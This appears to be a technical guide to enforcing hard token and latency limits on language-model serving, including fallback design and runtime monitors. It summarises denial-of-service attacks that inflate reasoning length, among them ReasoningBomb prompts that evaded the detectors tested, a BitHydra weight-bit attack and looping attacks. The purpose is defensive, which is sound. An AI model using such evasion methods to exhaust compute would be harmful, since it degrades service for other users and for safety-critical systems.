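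Some servers generate several tokens per step by having a small model draft them and the large model check them together. A program that checks the token count only between steps could exceed the limit by the length of a draft. The source code of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, handled this in July 2026 by calculating where in the draft the reasoning limit fell.

### Where to put the limits

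The serving engine is the program that runs the decoding loop, usually for many requests at once. It is the best place for the token limit because it can stop the computation itself, but it enforces only the limits that someone has set. In November 2026, vLLM's maximum applied to each output sequence, and one request could ask for several sequences, so a limit of 500 tokens with 20 sequences allowed 10,000 tokens. By default, vLLM accepted up to 16,384 sequences per request. Its list of settings also included one that makes generation continue past the end-of-sequence token. An operator who lets outsiders call such a server should therefore overwrite the values they send, since a default applies only when they leave the field empty. The same list contained no time limit, so the operator has to enforce the latency budget elsewhere.

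One place to enforce the limit is the gateway, a program that receives requests, checks who sent them and forwards them to the model servers. A gateway can reject an overlong prompt, lower an excessive token limit and time each request from its arrival, so that time in the queue counts. It cannot stop a computation directly, so it has to send the server a cancellation request. Some gateways also use a language model to screen requests, and that model needs its own limits. In one attack that Gu and colleagues list, screening models generated 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual.

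The client, the program that sends the request, is the weakest place for a limit because an attacker can write a client without one. Even when a legitimate client stops waiting after 10 seconds, the server may keep computing an answer that nobody will read. To prevent this, the client or gateway has to send a cancellation or close the connection, and the server has to detect this, stop generating and release the request's memory. Each program in between must pass the cancellation on. The operator should test the whole path by cancelling a long request and checking whether the processor's load falls.

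Retries multiply the server time wasted by an uncancelled request. Suppose an input keeps the server busy for 60 seconds, and the client gives up after 10 seconds and tries three more times, with the same timeout. The four attempts take 240 seconds of server time, and the client gives up on each before an answer arrives. If a gateway also makes up to three retries for each of the client's attempts, the total can reach 16 attempts and 960 seconds. The extra load slows other requests, which then time out and trigger more retries.

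A retry is useful after a brief network fault, but an input that made the model run long once will probably do so again, so after a timeout the system should usually go to the fallback. If it does retry, it should first cancel the old request and check that the time left covers both another attempt and the reserve. Only one program in the chain should handle retries. Limiting the number of queued actions, as OWASP advises, stops abandoned work from piling up indefinitely.

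Timeouts outside the operator's control can also end a request early. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a guide to the company's Claude models, warned that requests with more than 32,000 tokens of reasoning can hit system timeouts and limits on open connections. For such requests it recommended batch processing, which suits work that nobody is waiting for. A token limit gives an interactive service little protection if the connection will fail long before the limit is reached.

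### Settings that providers offer

A developer who calls a hosted model cannot edit the decoding loop and has to use the provider's settings. The table lists the main ones in 2026, taken from an OpenAI help page, Anthropic's guide and *Task budgets*, and Google Cloud's *Thinking*. Two posts by developers, *Responses API* (2026) and the undated *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, are the sources for the signals that OpenAI and Google return at the limit and for the name of Google's output limit.

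| Interface and date | Hard limit on output | Soft control of reasoning | Signal of truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses, June 2026 | `max_output_tokens` | `reasoning.effort` | status `incomplete`, reason `max_output_tokens` (February 2026) |
| Anthropic Messages, September to November 2026 | `max_tokens` | `effort`; `budget_tokens` on older models | `stop_reason` is `max_tokens` |
| Google Gemini, August 2026 | `maxOutputTokens` (undated) | `thinking_level` from Gemini 3; `thinking_budget` on earlier models | `finishReason` is `MAX_TOKENS` (undated) |

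Some settings called budgets are soft limits that a model can exceed. In September 2026, Anthropic described `budget_tokens` as a target for reasoning, and its models from Claude 4.7 onward rejected the setting. In November 2026, Anthropic offered a task budget for agents, which shows the model a countdown of the tokens it has left. The model may exceed this budget, for example when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than completing it, so Anthropic advised developers to set `max_tokens` as well. In August 2026, Google Cloud called `thinking_budget` a soft limit. OpenAI's help page describes a verbosity setting that influences the level of detail but does not impose a hard limit.

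Hard limits on total output include reasoning that the user never sees. In *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?*, Atty explained on OpenAI's behalf that `max_tokens` had meant both the number of tokens the model generated and the number the customer received. These numbers differ for the o1 models because their reasoning is hidden, so OpenAI renamed the setting for those models. A client that counts only the text it receives may count zero tokens while the model generates thousands. OpenAI's API reference (undated) defines the newer limit as an upper bound on visible and reasoning tokens together.

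Counting reasoning tokens towards the limit protects the budget, but the reasoning can use all of it and leave no answer. *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, an undated developer's report, describes a chat application that received reasoning events but no text because the model had used all 2,048 permitted tokens on reasoning. In the Gemini report, a limit of 100 tokens produced an empty reply after 99. An operator who sets a low limit on a reasoning model should therefore expect many empty replies, and the fallback has to work without any partial text.

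The signals of truncation are not fully reliable either. *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens* shows a response from September 2025 that was cut off at 200 tokens but was marked complete, with no reason given for the truncation. This is one developer's account, and OpenAI may since have fixed the fault. With almost no extra computation, the program can compare the number of tokens used with the limit, test whether the reply is empty and confirm that it contains every field the next stage needs.

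Settings can also interfere with each other. *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used* reports a test on a March 2026 version of that model. With reasoning switched off and no token limit, the model used no reasoning tokens. When the developer added a limit of 100 tokens, the model used all 100 on reasoning, leaving none for the answer. The limit itself still held, but the developer suggested removing it as a workaround. In a system with a deadline, that would replace an empty answer with one that might not arrive in time.

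A change of model can have a similar effect. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, as of June 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 reasons by default and sets the amount itself if the reasoning setting is left out. A reasoning budget of zero returns an error, and only an explicit "disabled" setting turns reasoning off. When a developer moves an application from a model that did not reason, reasoning can therefore consume the old token limit. Client software may adjust limits too. In July 2026, Docker said that its agent software automatically raises the minimum output limit for some internal calls, so that hidden reasoning leaves room for text. The operator should check the limit that actually reaches the provider.

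### Separate limits for reasoning

Someone who runs an open model on their own server can also set a hard limit on the reasoning trace. Many reasoning models mark the start and end of the trace with special tokens. vLLM's code from July 2026 counts the tokens between these markers. When the count reaches the limit, the code changes the next-token scores to force the model to produce the end marker, and the model then begins its answer. If the model opens another reasoning section after a forced end, the code closes it immediately. NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)*, undated documentation for the company's serving software, describes the same method as a hard upper limit.

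The answer still needs a limit, because closing the reasoning trace does not limit the length of the text that follows. An undated example from PaddlePaddle, whose FastDeploy software also serves open models, allows 200 tokens for reasoning out of a total of 512, which leaves at least 312 for the answer. In the driving example, an operator might allow 80 of the 111 tokens for reasoning and keep 31 for the decision.

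A reasoning limit can also fail without an error message. vLLM does not enforce the limit unless the operator has configured how the model marks its reasoning. In *thinking_token_budget silently ignored when passed via extra_args in vLLM 0.18.0*, a user reports that the limit had no effect when sent in a field for additional arguments. This is plausible, since vLLM's built-in sampling code does not use that field, according to its documentation from November 2026. On some inputs, the user's model also wrote its reasoning as ordinary text without the markers, so a program that counts tokens between markers would have missed it even with the right setting. A limit on total output catches all of these failures. Before relying on a reasoning limit, the operator should set it very low, send a question that normally needs a long trace, and check that the trace ends where it should.

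vLLM also offered an early stop for repetition in November 2026. The operator chooses how long a repeated pattern may be and how many times it may occur before generation ends. This can save most of the budget when a model falls into a loop, but varied text passes the check however long it becomes.

### Why only a hard limit guarantees a maximum

Gu and colleagues distinguish four strengths of control over reasoning length. Hard runtime enforcement, such as a token cap, guarantees that the length won't exceed the maximum the operator configured. Statistically controlled stopping limits the risk of stopping at a bad point, provided that stated assumptions about the inputs hold. Learned length control makes answers shorter in tests, and prompt guidance is only a request for brevity.

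Prompt guidance is the easiest method to add. Concise CoT (chain of thought, another name for the reasoning trace) instructs the model to reason concisely. It reduced response length by about 48% with negligible loss of accuracy on non-mathematical tasks. TALE estimates a question's difficulty, derives a token budget from it and puts that budget in the prompt. Both can save a good deal of money on ordinary traffic. But the model may exceed the requested length, and Gu and colleagues note that a malicious client can remove or alter the instruction.

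CoT-Valve avoids the second problem by changing the model itself. It identifies a direction in the model's weights that controls the length of reasoning, then uses a small set of added weights to adjust the model along that direction. The operator can choose the size of the adjustment. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, this shortened reasoning by about 70%, from 741 to 225 tokens, with less than a 0.2% drop in accuracy. However, at the speed in the driving example, 225 tokens would still take 15.5 seconds.

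A simple calculation shows why training cannot provide a maximum. Let *pᵢ* be the chance that the model ends its answer at step *i*, given that it has not already ended. The chance that it is still running after *n* steps is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*).

If an answer has a 1% chance of ending at each token, about 0.7% of answers are still running after 500 tokens. If a hostile input lowers that chance to 0.1%, about 61% are still running. Training and prompts can only change these probabilities, whereas a hard limit stops every answer by 500 tokens, whatever the probabilities are.

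Statistically controlled stopping has a related weakness. Its guarantee holds only under assumptions that an attacker can violate by choosing inputs unlike those the operator used to set the stopping rule.

A hard token limit enforced outside the model still stops generation when the model's weights are damaged. Gu and colleagues describe BitHydra, an attack that changes one to four bits in a model's stored weights so that the model no longer ends its answers. A learned tendency toward brevity may not survive such a change, since it depends on the weights.

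Detectors offer no such guarantee. ReasoningBomb evaded detectors that examined the input, the output or both in 98.4% to 99.8% of cases. Gu and colleagues treat this as evidence against those particular detectors. Better ones may follow, but an attacker can keep searching for inputs they miss. Soft controls are still useful alongside a hard limit because they shorten ordinary answers, so fewer reach the limit and trigger the fallback.

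### Limiting what enters a stage and what leaves it

A hard limit restricts only what it counts, so its position in the pipeline matters. Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit the work entering a resource-intensive stage, from emission caps, which limit the results leaving it. An admission cap bounds the work of the stage itself. An emission cap bounds the work of the next stage, but it reduces the work of its own stage only if that stage can stop once it has produced enough results.

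In token-by-token decoding, each output token takes one decoding step, so a limit of 400 output tokens is also a limit of 400 steps. Prefill happens before the first output token, so it needs a separate limit on prompt length, applied when the request arrives.

Object detection shows what happens when the two limits differ. Many detectors first propose many overlapping boxes around possible objects. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then keeps the box with the highest confidence, removes others that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. In the worst case, NMS compares every pair of boxes. In the Groundswell experiment, an ordinary image produced 101 boxes, which form 5,050 pairs, while the stealthier attack produced 13,000 boxes, which form about 84 million.

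Monteuuis and colleagues, whose work the survey reviews, tested a limit on the number of detections that Ultralytics reports. Under four attacks with the default limit of 300, the detector reported between 152 and 300 objects. With the limit reduced to 10, it reported 6 to 8, close to the 5 it reported on ordinary images under the same limit. Ultralytics applies this limit after NMS has finished, so all the candidates still went through that slow step, and the attacks may still have slowed the detector. The test counted reported objects and did not measure how long NMS took.

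NMS could in principle stop once it had kept 10 boxes, which for 13,000 candidates would cut the comparisons after sorting from 84 million to about 130,000. The implementation that Ultralytics uses finds every box to keep before discarding the excess, so the lower limit does not reduce its work. To bound that work, the operator has to restrict the number of candidates before NMS begins.

The exit limit only partly protects the tracker that receives the detections. SlowTrack's false objects accumulate over many frames, which raised the average number of stored tracks from 20.5 to 1,677.7, and the attack still worked with a limit of 500 detections per frame. TrackShield's entry limits bound the matching work but not the work done before it. TrackShield's developers tested them with a tracker that first compares the appearance of every detected object. Under attack, the tracking stage took 10.94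 seconds, and 10.85 of those went to the comparison, which ran before the entry limits applied.

Both kinds of limit can discard real objects. Monteuuis and colleagues chose a limit of 10 to match the largest number of objects in their test images, but a busy street can contain more. For a different attack on trackers, one entry limit brought the total running time back to within 1% of normal, but on one detector it admitted only 42% of genuine detections. A car that discards more than half of its genuine detections to respond on time may not be safer than one that responds late.

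The same mistake is possible with a language model. If a gateway waits for a 4,000-token reply and then trims it to 200 tokens, the user sees a short answer after the full delay. A reasoning model told to answer in one sentence may still generate thousands of hidden tokens first. If the server generates 20 answers and returns only the best, a limit on the returned text does not cover the other 19. In each case, the operator has to count tokens as the model generates them, including those that nobody will see.

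## Deciding when to switch

Code that stops the model on time also needs to know how late it can leave the switch to the fallback. Counted from the moment the deadline starts to run, the latest safe moment is

*S* = *D* − *L* − *W* − *J*.

*D* is again the deadline and *L* the time that later stages need. *W* is the longest the fallback can take, from the switch to passing on its result, and *J* is a margin for jitter (small irregular delays). The reserve is *W* + *J*.

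*W* has to be a maximum. If the fallback usually takes half a second but sometimes takes two, *W* is two seconds. If the fallback is itself a language model, it needs its own hard token limit, because otherwise its running time has no upper bound. *J* covers delays outside the fallback, such as a timer that fires late or a decoding step that overruns its estimate. An operator can measure it by forcing the switch several thousand times under heavy load and recording how late the fallback starts each time. Adding these two near-worst cases is reasonable because a busy machine can slow the timer and the fallback at the same moment.

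### Cold and parallel fallbacks

In the driving example, *D* is 10 seconds and *L* is zero. Suppose the fallback is a small model that takes at most 1.15 seconds to load into memory, 0.5 seconds to run and 0.05 seconds to pass on its result, and that *J* is 0.3 seconds. If the system loads the small model only at the switch (a cold start), *W* is 1.7 seconds and *S* is 8.0 seconds. The large model then has time to generate 111 tokens.

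The system could instead start the small model alongside the large one on every request, using a separate processor. The small model's answer would be ready long before the switch, so the fallback would take only the 0.05 seconds needed to pass it on. This would move *S* to 9.65 seconds and give the large model time for 136 tokens.

The table compares these two arrangements with two others, assuming that 1% of requests are still running when the fallback has to start. Processor time includes loading and running the small model.

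| Arrangement | Small model starts | Large model stops by | Token budget | Small model's processor time per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | at the switch | 8.0 s | 111 | 1,650 s |
| Loaded but idle | at the switch | 9.15 s | 129 | 500 s |
| Parallel | with every request | 9.65 s | 136 | 50,000 s |
| Overlapping | at 8.0 s | 9.65 s | 136 | 1,650 s |

The parallel fallback uses about 30 times as much processor time as the cold one. If an ordinary answer takes the large model 3.3 seconds, a parallel fallback adds about 15% to the total, and a cold one adds 0.5%. Keeping the small model loaded but idle gains most of the extra tokens for very little computation, but it occupies memory continuously.

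In the overlapping arrangement, the system starts the small model at 8.0 seconds but lets the large one continue until 9.65, and uses the large model's answer if it arrives in time. This combines the token budget of the parallel arrangement with the cost of the cold one, but it needs a second processor. As with the cold start, if the small model fails to load at 8.0 seconds, there is no time to try anything else. A parallel fallback would have shown the fault in the first two seconds.

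The comparison changes under attack. Once more than about 30% of requests reach the switch, cold starts use more processor time than running the small model every time. Many cold starts at once also compete for memory, so a *W* that the operator measured on single requests will be too short.

A short deadline may leave no choice. For the car with an obstacle 40 metres ahead, *D* was 1.7 seconds. With a cold start, *S* is −0.3 seconds, so the moment to switch has passed before the request begins. With a parallel fallback, *S* is 1.35 seconds, so the large model has time to generate 11 tokens.

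A parallel answer can also go stale. If the small model runs only once, at the start, its answer describes a scene almost ten seconds old by the time of the switch. Running it again every second on a fresh image would solve this but take ten times the compute. None of this matters much if the fallback is a simple stop command that the vehicle's controller always has ready, since *W* is then close to zero.

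### A warning from the first 32 tokens

The system may also switch before *S*. If a run is going to hit the limit, the time until then is wasted, and an earlier switch would leave time for a slower but better fallback. To do this, the system must be able to recognise a long run from its beginning.

Han and colleagues have the most direct evidence that this is possible. They compared the openings of long and short replies and gave each word a weight, the logarithm of how much more often it appeared in the long ones. A reply's score is the sum of the weights of the words in its first 32 tokens. Across 3,000 records, the score had a rank correlation of 0.73 with how long the full run took. The first 32 tokens of slow replies took 2.5 to 3 seconds to generate, while full runs could take more than 80 seconds. In the driving example, a warning at 2.7 seconds would come 5.3 seconds before the cold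 fallback has to start.

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if the score orders the runs exactly by running time, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A monitor needs a threshold, and the correlation does not determine the two rates the operator needs to know for that threshold: the share of long runs that score above it (the detection rate) and the share of ordinary runs that do (the false-alarm rate).

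Two monitors whose scores have nearly the same rank correlation with running time can differ so much in accuracy that only one is useful. Suppose half the runs are slow, every slow run scores higher than every fast one, and the order within each half is random. The rank correlation is then 0.75, and a threshold between the halves makes no mistakes. If score and running time instead follow a joint normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.73, a threshold at the median score catches only 77% of the slower half and wrongly flags 23% of the faster half.

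The way Han and colleagues collected their records makes the figure even harder to interpret. They built the score to search for attacks without running every candidate text to the end, and they did not test it as a defence. In each round, they fully timed only the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring candidates out of 50, and leaving out the middle usually raises a correlation. Every record also came from a scene with an inserted text, so the data provide no false-alarm rate for ordinary scenes. The word weights and running times came from the same model, and another model or task would probably need new weights.

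The score also arrives too late for short deadlines. A car that has time for 11 tokens cannot wait for 32.

### Other signs during generation

An attack can leave the answer correct, so Gu and colleagues list signals to monitor other than answer quality: timing, repetition, truncation, confidence and unusual inputs.

The simplest signal is the number of tokens generated so far. In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) define an Over-Generation Factor as the number of tokens generated divided by the model's context window. The context window is the amount of text the model can handle at once. They use the factor to compare two automated attackers that could see only the model's outputs. On Phi-3, the weaker attacker reached an average factor of 1.39 and the stronger one 2.70. With the stronger attacker, 46% of trials ran to the generation limit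 without ending.

This factor is useful for comparing attacks, but an alarm based on it would be slow. For a model with a 4,096-token window, a factor of 1 means 4,096 tokens, or four and a half minutes at the speed in the driving example. Dividing by the length of ordinary answers would work better. If 99% of trusted answers end within 60 tokens, an alarm at the 61st has a false-alarm rate of about 1% on similar traffic, and the operator knows this rate before turning the alarm on. A more elaborate monitor should perform better than this simple counter.

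Repetition is a more specific sign. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopLLM*, tested a rule that stops generation when one token occurs too many times in a row. On Llama3-8B, the rule reduced the success rate of an attack that causes single-token loops from 93% to 14%. For an attack that causes loops of a whole phrase, the success rate fell only from 79% to 76%. A rule for longer repeated patterns, like the one in vLLM, might catch those loops, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

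One proposed monitor would stop the model when its output entropy settles at a low value. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If the possible next tokens have probabilities *pᵢ*, the entropy is −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*. It is close to zero when one token is almost certain and high when many are about equally likely. In a loop, each repetition makes the next one more predictable, so entropy falls. Average output entropy was 0.278 for ordinary inputs, 0.147 for phrase loops and 0.082 for single-token loops.

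Such a monitor would also miss two earlier attacks that lengthen the output by delaying its end. In the same measurements, their average entropies were 0.263 and 0.285, almost the same as ordinary text. These figures are averages, so they do not show how often a harmless reply has entropy as low as a loop's, and a long table or a quoted contract might well have entropy that low. Li and colleagues did not test the monitor and warn that tracking entropy adds substantial computation. The added computation may be modest for someone who runs the model, since the decoding software already has the probabilities, but a customer of a hosted service may not receive them all.

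A monitor could also use the probability of the end-of-sequence token to estimate how close the model is to finishing its answer. That probability is close to zero in the middle of any sentence, so a single reading means little. The monitor would have to compare readings at points where an answer could plausibly stop.

Another approach predicts the length before generation starts. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict the length of a reasoning trace from the model's internal values after it has read the prompt. Each prediction takes about 0.2 milliseconds. The correlation between predicted and true length was 0.75 on the model the network was trained for and 0.56 on others, so the predictions accounted for about 56% and 31% of the variation in length. Like the 32-token score, this predictor was used to develop an attack, and Liu and colleagues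 did not test it as a warning.

In *FROST*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) look for reasoning that contributes nothing. They call a sentence in the trace an outlier if it has low entropy and receives little attention (the weight an earlier token has when the model computes a later one). Such sentences are often repeated checks of earlier steps. Han and colleagues cite this work in support of runtime monitoring, but FROST changes the attention calculation and retrains the model. It cut token use by 69.68% on average on mathematics problems, which makes it a strong soft limit. It would be hard to turn into an alarm, because Luo and colleagues measure a sentence's contribution by the attention it receives when the final answer begins, after the reasoning has ended. A monitor could use only the attention from the reasoning so far, and would need access to the model's internals.

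### A stopping rule with a statistical guarantee

With most of these signals, the operator has to guess a threshold. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) chooses its thresholds from data, so that the risk of stopping wrongly stays below a target. At each paragraph break in the reasoning trace, the system measures how confident the model would be if it had to answer now. It stops if confidence exceeds an upper threshold, because the model has probably found its answer. It also stops if confidence falls below a lower threshold, because a model that makes no progress will probably not solve the problem. The lower threshold rises as the model uses more tokens.

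Each threshold has its own risk. For the upper one, it is the share of all questions on which the system stops confidently with a wrong answer. For the lower one, the loss on a question is the share of the remaining steps at which the model would have had the right answer. To set a threshold, the operator takes questions with known answers, calculates the average loss for each candidate value and adds a correction for the size of the sample. Only candidates whose corrected risk is below the target ε qualify, and the operator picks the one that wastes the fewest steps. The guarantee is

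P(risk ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the random choice of calibration questions. With ε = 5% and δ = 10%, at least nine in ten calibration samples would lead to a threshold whose true risk is no more than 5%.

The correction can be large. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the simplest methods, gives a correction of √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)) for *n* questions. With δ = 10%, that is about 15 percentage points for 50 questions and 1.5 for 5,000. Tighter methods exist, but a small sample still cannot support a strict target. Wang and colleagues tested their correction on competition mathematics, using 40 random data splits with 50 calibration questions each. The measured risk stayed below the target when they applied the correction, but often exceeded it when they did not.

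The guarantee holds only if the calibration questions resemble those the system will receive, the risk moves in one direction as the threshold changes, and adding the lower threshold does not increase the risk from the upper one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the last two conditions can be verified only with large samples. When they calibrated on short reasoning traces and tested on long ones, the lower threshold did not reliably meet its target, though the method did hold when they moved between mathematics and science questions. An attacker who deliberately lengthens reasoning causes much the same shift from short to long traces.

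Even when every assumption holds, the method limits errors, not running time. With only an upper threshold, the model never reached the required confidence on many unsolvable problems and ran to the maximum budget. Adding a lower threshold ended most of these runs early, but an input can still keep the model's confidence between the two thresholds. If each confidence check needs a ten-token trial answer, it takes 0.66 seconds at the speed in the driving example, which counts against the latency budget.

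*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses the same kind of statistics to certify a fixed token budget, which serves as the baseline for every learned stopping rule. This is a sensible test, since a fixed budget is simpler and needs no access to the model's confidence. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. Learn-then-Test keeps the risk below a target with a stated confidence, as in the formula above. Conformal risk control bounds only the expected risk, so the risk from a particular calibration may exceed the bound.

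*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) keeps the hard token budget and applies conformal risk control after the model has finished. Its method, Tail-CRC, uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens to decide whether to submit the answer, and controls the average rate of wrong submissions. In a system with a fallback, an answer that arrives on time but fails this test could also trigger the switch, if the test ends before *S*.

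### How an attack evaded its detectors

Liu and colleagues tested three detection schemes on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. The first checked the prompt with a filter for unnaturally unpredictable text and used GPT-4o to judge whether the prompt was meant to cause excessive reasoning. 99.8% of ReasoningBomb's prompts passed. In the second, GPT-4o judged the first 2,000 tokens of the output, and 98.7% passed. The third blocked a request if either of the first two flagged it, and 98.4% still passed.

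The same detectors flagged every prompt from two older attacks, AutoDoS and Engorgio, but failed against attacks written in natural language. Even prompts that Liu and colleagues got by simply asking an ordinary language model to write them passed the combined scheme 98.4% of the time. Output length would not have cleanly separated hostile from harmless inputs either, since the attack's outputs averaged 19,698 tokens and those for legitimate competition problems averaged 12,662.

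None of the three schemes measured entropy, running length or the chance of ending, and the judge had no training for the task. But Liu and colleagues designed the attack so that the reasoning resembles real problem solving, which leaves a loop detector little to find. The output judge also needs 2,000 tokens before it starts, so in the driving example it would start after 132 seconds, well past the deadline.

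The safest arrangement is to let a monitor trigger the switch early but never delay it. If the monitor raises an alarm at time *A*, the system switches at the earlier of *A* and *S*, or sooner if the model reaches its token limit. If the monitor misses the attack, crashes or takes too long, the ordinary hard limit still applies. The monitor should run in parallel with the decoding loop so that the loop never waits for it. Even if the monitor performs well in tests, the operator should not raise the token limit or shorten the reserve, because meeting the deadline would then depend on the monitor.

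### What false alarms cost

When attacks are rare, even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and the monitor catches every attack but also flags 1% of ordinary requests. In a million requests there are 100 attacks and 999,900 ordinary requests, of which 9,999 trigger a false alarm. Only 100 of the 10,099 alarms, or about 1%, are real. In general, if a share *r* of requests are attacks, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

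*rd* / [*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*].

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Liu and colleagues report no false alarms on a set of short factual questions and 1.1% on competition problems. The competition set has only 30 problems, so the 1.1% may come from a single reply in repeated runs, and there are far too few cases to establish a rate of 0.01%. With the combined scheme's detection rate of 1.6% and a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, a million requests would produce one or two real alarms and about 11,000 false ones.

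Whether a 1% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If it stops the large model, the system loses 9,999 ordinary answers per million requests. In return, it stops 100 attacks at 2.7 seconds instead of 8.0, which saves about 530 seconds of processor time. That is a poor trade for most services. A robot that decides ten times a second would fall back unnecessarily every ten seconds on average, and if the fallback is to stop, the robot will hardly move.

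An alarm can instead start the small model early while the large one continues to its hard limit. A false alarm then uses half a second of the small model's time, and no answer is lost. The 9,999 false alarms would use about 5,000 seconds of processor time per million requests, compared with 500,000 for a fallback that always runs in parallel. This saves no processor time on the large model, but it gives the fallback several more seconds to run.

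Alarms are more reliable when attacks are common. If one request in ten is hostile, the same monitor raises 100,000 real alarms and 9,000 false ones per million requests, so 92% are real. An operator could therefore let alarms stop the large model only while an unusually high share of requests is reaching the hard limit. However, an attacker might create that condition on purpose to cut off other people's answers.

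## Choosing the fallback policy

Whether a clock or an alarm triggers the switch, the system needs another way to reach a decision. To compare the options, suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour when its camera captures an obstruction 155 metres ahead. The car covers 139 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 16 metres to stop, so the brakes must engage within 10 seconds. A driving assistant, as fast as the model in the earlier driving example, must decide whether the car should continue, slow down, change lanes or stop. After 8 seconds it is still generating. Of the 2 seconds in reserve, the system needs 0.3 for irregular delays and 0.05 to pass on the result, so the fallback has 1.65 seconds to produce a decision.

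### Forcing an answer from unfinished reasoning

The model has already worked on the problem for 8 seconds, and the fallback that needs the least extra computation uses that work. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for this, called budget forcing, in *s1*. They trained a general-purpose model on 1,000 worked examples, then used code to control how long it reasoned. At the limit, the code closed the trace, as vLLM's does, and optionally added "Final Answer:". The model then gave its best answer so far. The code could also lengthen the reasoning by suppressing the end marker and appending "Wait", but that isn't useful in a system with a deadline.

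The prompt and the unfinished trace are already in the model's cache, so the forced answer can start at once. In 1.65 seconds the driving assistant can generate 25 tokens, enough for one of the four actions and a few words of explanation. A developer who cannot edit the decoding loop needs a second call to the model. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes a version in which a token limit ends the first call. The code then appends the end marker and the beginning of an answer, which is "Final Answer:" for mathematics and science and the opening of a code block for programming. If the server takes the usual 0.62 seconds to process the prompt and trace again, the assistant has time for only 15 tokens. This method is unavailable if the provider hides the trace.

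A second call must also fit within the token budget. *BOSS* (2026), a method that divides a fixed budget among several calls, counts the prompt and output tokens of every call and sets a maximum for each output. Before a call, the system can add the tokens already used, the length of the new prompt and the maximum output. If the sum is within the budget, the call cannot exceed it.

Budget forcing works better when the answer has its own token budget, as in the earlier split of 111 tokens into 80 for reasoning and 31 for the decision. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested separate budgets in *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* and got better results than with plain truncation or the s1 method at various total budgets. The gain is probably small for a driving assistant that only has to name an action, but an answer that is a program or a medical summary may need hundreds of tokens.

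Xu and colleagues also trained models to answer from incomplete reasoning by cutting the reasoning off after about 1,000 tokens and rewarding the model for what it still got right. A programming model without this training scored below 10% on a coding benchmark at budgets under 4,000 tokens, while the trained version scored 37.3% with 1,000 tokens for reasoning and 1,000 for the answer. Good results with unlimited reasoning do not guarantee good forced answers, so developers should test forced answers on the exact model the system will use.

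The two phases can use models of different sizes. In *Star Elastic* (2026), a smaller model nested inside a larger one does the reasoning, and the larger one writes the answer. This combination worked best in the paper's experiments. The smaller model can generate more reasoning before the deadline, but the system recomputes the cache when it changes models, and the reserve has to cover that time.

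The main weakness of a forced answer is that it looks just like a finished one. The output "continue" looks the same whether the model settled on that action long ago or is guessing. An attack makes this worse because the trace contains whatever distracted the model. In one slow reply that Han and colleagues examined, the model kept switching between the real scene and a hypothetical one. If the code had closed the trace at the wrong moment, it could have produced a decision about the hypothetical scene.

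The software that reads the answer can also introduce errors. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes tests in which a program looked for a boxed answer, then for the phrase "the answer is", and finally for the last number in the text. The last rule is convenient for marking mathematics problems, but it produces an "answer" from almost any unfinished calculation. A vehicle needs a stricter rule that accepts exactly one permitted action after the end marker and treats everything else as a failure.

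In the same tests, the token counter had to start in reasoning mode because the prompt template had already opened the reasoning section. If the counter had been set to start when the model generated the opening marker, it would never have started, and the budget would have had no effect.

### Returning part of an answer

Han and colleagues also suggest a structured partial answer, which needs no further generation. The developer tells the model to write its answer in fields with the most important first, such as the action, the target speed and the reason. When the software switches to the fallback, it uses the fields that the model has completed. If the model has completed the action and the target speed, the truncated answer omits only the reason.

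With a reasoning model, though, the fields may still be empty after 8 seconds because the model writes its answer after its reasoning trace. The developer can have the model write a provisional action first and correct it later if necessary. This adds a few tokens to every request and gives the system an early decision, but one based on less reasoning.

A truncated instruction can also mean something very different from the full one. If the assistant is writing "Proceed only after the pedestrian has crossed" and the limit stops it after the first word, the car receives an order to proceed. The software should accept a field only once the model has closed it, and every action on the list must be acceptable without the fields that follow.

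### Using a short-reasoning mode

The system can ask the same model for a short trace instead of interrupting a long one. *ThinkSwitcher* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that several reasoning models answer much more briefly when an empty reasoning section follows the user's question. On one algebra problem, a model reached the same correct answer with 1,085 tokens instead of 7,591.

Their system chooses between the short and long modes before generation starts. To train it, they had a model attempt each question eight times in each mode and recorded how often it succeeded. A small network learned to predict both success rates from the model's internal representation of the question. The system uses the long mode if

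predicted success with long reasoning − predicted success with short reasoning ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. In the main tests, τ was between 0.03 and 0.05, so long reasoning had to promise an improvement of 3 to 5 percentage points.

The table gives average results for a model with 7 billion parameters on seven sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
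|---|---|---|
| Always long | 64.6% | 7,617 |
| Always short | 46.0% | 1,079 |
| Random choice, long three times in four | 58.9% | 5,918 |
| ThinkSwitcher | 62.8% | 5,405 |

ThinkSwitcher was more accurate than the random choice and used fewer tokens, so its predictions were useful. Across three model sizes, it reduced computation by 20% to 30% but lowered average accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points.

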